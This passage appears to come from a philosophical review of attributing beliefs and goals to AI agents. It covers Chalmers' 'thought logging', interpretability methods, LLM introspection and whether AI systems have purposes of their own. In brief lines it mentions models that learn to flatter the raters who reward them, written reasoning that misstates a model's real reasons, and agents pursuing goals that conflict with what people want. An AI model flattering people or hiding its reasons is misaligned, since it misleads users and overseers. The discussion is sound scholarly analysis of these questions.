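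The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which one system would list another's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, the goal of moving it there, and then the move. A complete log could be infinite, since anyone who believes it is raining arguably also believes it is raining or snowing, raining or windy, and so on. The log could instead list only the attitudes that are active or most important.

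David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974: work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody knows enough about a person's brain to do this. But developers know nearly everything about a neural network's connections and activity, and can find out what it would do in other circumstances. Chalmers proposes to start from these facts and relevant facts about the system's surroundings.

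We would still need a theory of content to get from these facts to attitudes. Chalmers says that most theories rely on information, use or both. Roughly, information concerns what brings a state about, and use concerns what the system does because of it. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition. Use works better for abstract concepts, but often leaves their content indeterminate. A theory that could support a log would therefore probably need both, but no complete theory exists yet. Existing methods each provide part of what a log would need:

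| Method | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing which activity produces an answer | Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome | The edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome |
| Training a decoder | One decoder worked out which country each person in a small imaginary world lived in | Researchers need to know the true answers first |
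| Sparse autoencoders, which redescribe activity as a few active features out of millions | Strengthening one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge | The features mostly correspond to concepts, not whole propositions |
| Reading the reasoning that a model writes out | The reasoning is already in sentences and may mention goals | It often misstates or omits the model's real reasons |

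It isn't clear how to extend the first three methods to goals. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model flattered people. This might mean that the model had the goal of flattering them, but people can flatter others without having that goal, or even the concept of flattery.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single correct log of an AI agent's attitudes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes could make equally good sense of an agent, as Quine and Davidson thought was true of people. The log's contents would then depend on choices its designers had made beforehand.

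This is a serious problem for a log based on behavior alone. Chalmers can also appeal to a system's internal workings and its connections to the world, which could rule out an interpretation that systematically swapped Paris and Rome. Some indeterminacy would probably remain, as it does with the frog. But even if researchers couldn't tell from a log whether a state was about a file or the text in the file, they could still distinguish the goal of deleting it from the belief that somebody had deleted it.

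Chalmers also wants the project to go ahead without settling whether AI systems have minds. He therefore allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it aims at a certain temperature. Attitudes can then be logged for many systems, but a log entry wouldn't by itself show that a system has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### Could a model report its own states?

A model that could describe its own states accurately might be able to write its own log. One explanation for this ability is that the model has higher-order representations, which are representations of its own states. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Patrick Butlin argues that there is some initial but inconclusive evidence that language models have them.

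It is hard to get better evidence from what a model writes. *skepticism about introspection in llms* gives the example of a creature trained to make a sound when it sees red. When it sees an apple and makes the sound, it could be responding to a representation of its own experience or just to the apple. Similarly, if somebody asks a model what it is thinking about, the Texas features might cause it to write "Texas" even if nothing in the model represents those features. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model might also be responding to surface cues, and that behavior alone can't establish strong claims about introspection.

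A better test would be to find a state that seems to represent the Texas features and change it while leaving the features alone. If the model then gave a different report of its thoughts but still answered questions about Texas correctly, this would support Butlin's hypothesis.

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that real introspection takes more than representing one's own mental states in a way that can guide behavior. That may be right, but accurate reports would be enough for a log. Beliefs don't seem to require higher-order representations either, since a dog can presumably believe there is food in its bowl without representing that belief.

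### Goals that undo one another

If a system kept undoing its own work, interpretivists would find little reason to attribute any goals to it. So anything that counts as an agent on their view must be fairly coherent. Realists, by contrast, can determine the content of each state separately, from its causes, effects and history. On their view, a system could in principle have many real representations of goals that constantly worked against one another.

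Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists should add coherence to their account of what makes something an agent. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants to keep their friends' respect. They need to weigh these goals against each other fairly consistently. If they gave up food for respect at one moment and did the opposite shortly afterwards, they might achieve neither goal, however good they were at working out how to achieve each one.

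For Shea, coherence is a matter of degree, and people are often incoherent. But the more complex a system's ways of choosing what to do, the more easily one action can undermine another, and the more the system needs a way to prevent this. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program both fast and easy to read. If it rewrites a function for speed, then for readability, then for speed again, each step may make sense, but the program won't get any better. Engineers who want to build agents therefore have to design or train them to make consistent trade-offs.

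A patchwork of different influences on a model's behavior doesn't by itself show that the model lacks goals of its own, since people's motives come from many sources too. It matters more whether the model balances its goals in a stable way.

Sprevak and Fallon suggest that realists should perhaps attribute an agent's representations all together instead of one by one. That goes further than Shea's argument requires. Researchers could work out separately what each state represents, then check whether the system uses those states coherently. If it doesn't, it may be less of an agent, but its states could still have content.

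### Whose purposes does an agent serve?

A coherent agent could still be pursuing somebody else's goals. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that this is true of all current AI agents. Unlike rocks and glaciers, they act for purposes, but those purposes come from outside the system. Organisms have purposes of their own because, in nature, purposes arise together with goal-directed behavior, and each supports the other. Shea thinks nothing like this happens in current AI systems, even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want.

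People can give a model a goal without meaning to. Suppose raters reward a model for answers they like, and it learns to flatter them. Their approval produced that goal, even if they didn't want flattery.

Shea's criterion is where a purpose comes from, not what the agent is made of. *Naturalizing relevance realization* instead holds that organisms have goals of their own because they continually produce and maintain themselves, while machines can only have purposes that something else imposes on them. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) similarly argues that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, partly because it isn't the product of its own activity. Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and already sees "tiny hints" of this. For the verdict to change, a system's purposes would have to develop along with its behavior instead of coming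 from a prompt or a training target.

*Interrogating artificial agency* describes one way an AI system might come to have goals of its own. An organism's goals are its own because they help to keep it alive, and one could try to build an artificial system that maintains itself and adapts in a similar way. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports an early experiment in which a drive developed from the consequences of behavior, although nobody had given the controller a task. The paper attributes agency only to the continuing population and its bodies, not to any individual controller, and the experiment didn't connect the drive to a system capable of general reasoning. Shea thinks developers don't have to take this route and could instead make AI systems more powerful as tools, with purposes still coming only from living things.

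The strongest opposing view is that it doesn't matter where a goal came from. On Stalnaker's account, wanting a party is being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true. The inhabitant of Smallville has this disposition, even though somebody wrote the goal into its description. People also get many of their goals from parents and employers, and we still consider those goals their own.

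Shea could reply that an employee usually takes on an employer's goal for reasons of their own, such as needing the money, whereas the inhabitant of Smallville had no earlier purpose that the party would serve. This difference is real, but the inhabitant could still have a desire for a party, in Stalnaker's sense, while acting for an imposed purpose.

The difference matters more when we ask whether it would be bad for the inhabitant if nobody came to the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it might be, because on some theories an agent's life goes better when it gets what it wants. But if only an agent's own goals count, a failed party would be a setback only for the people who set the goal.
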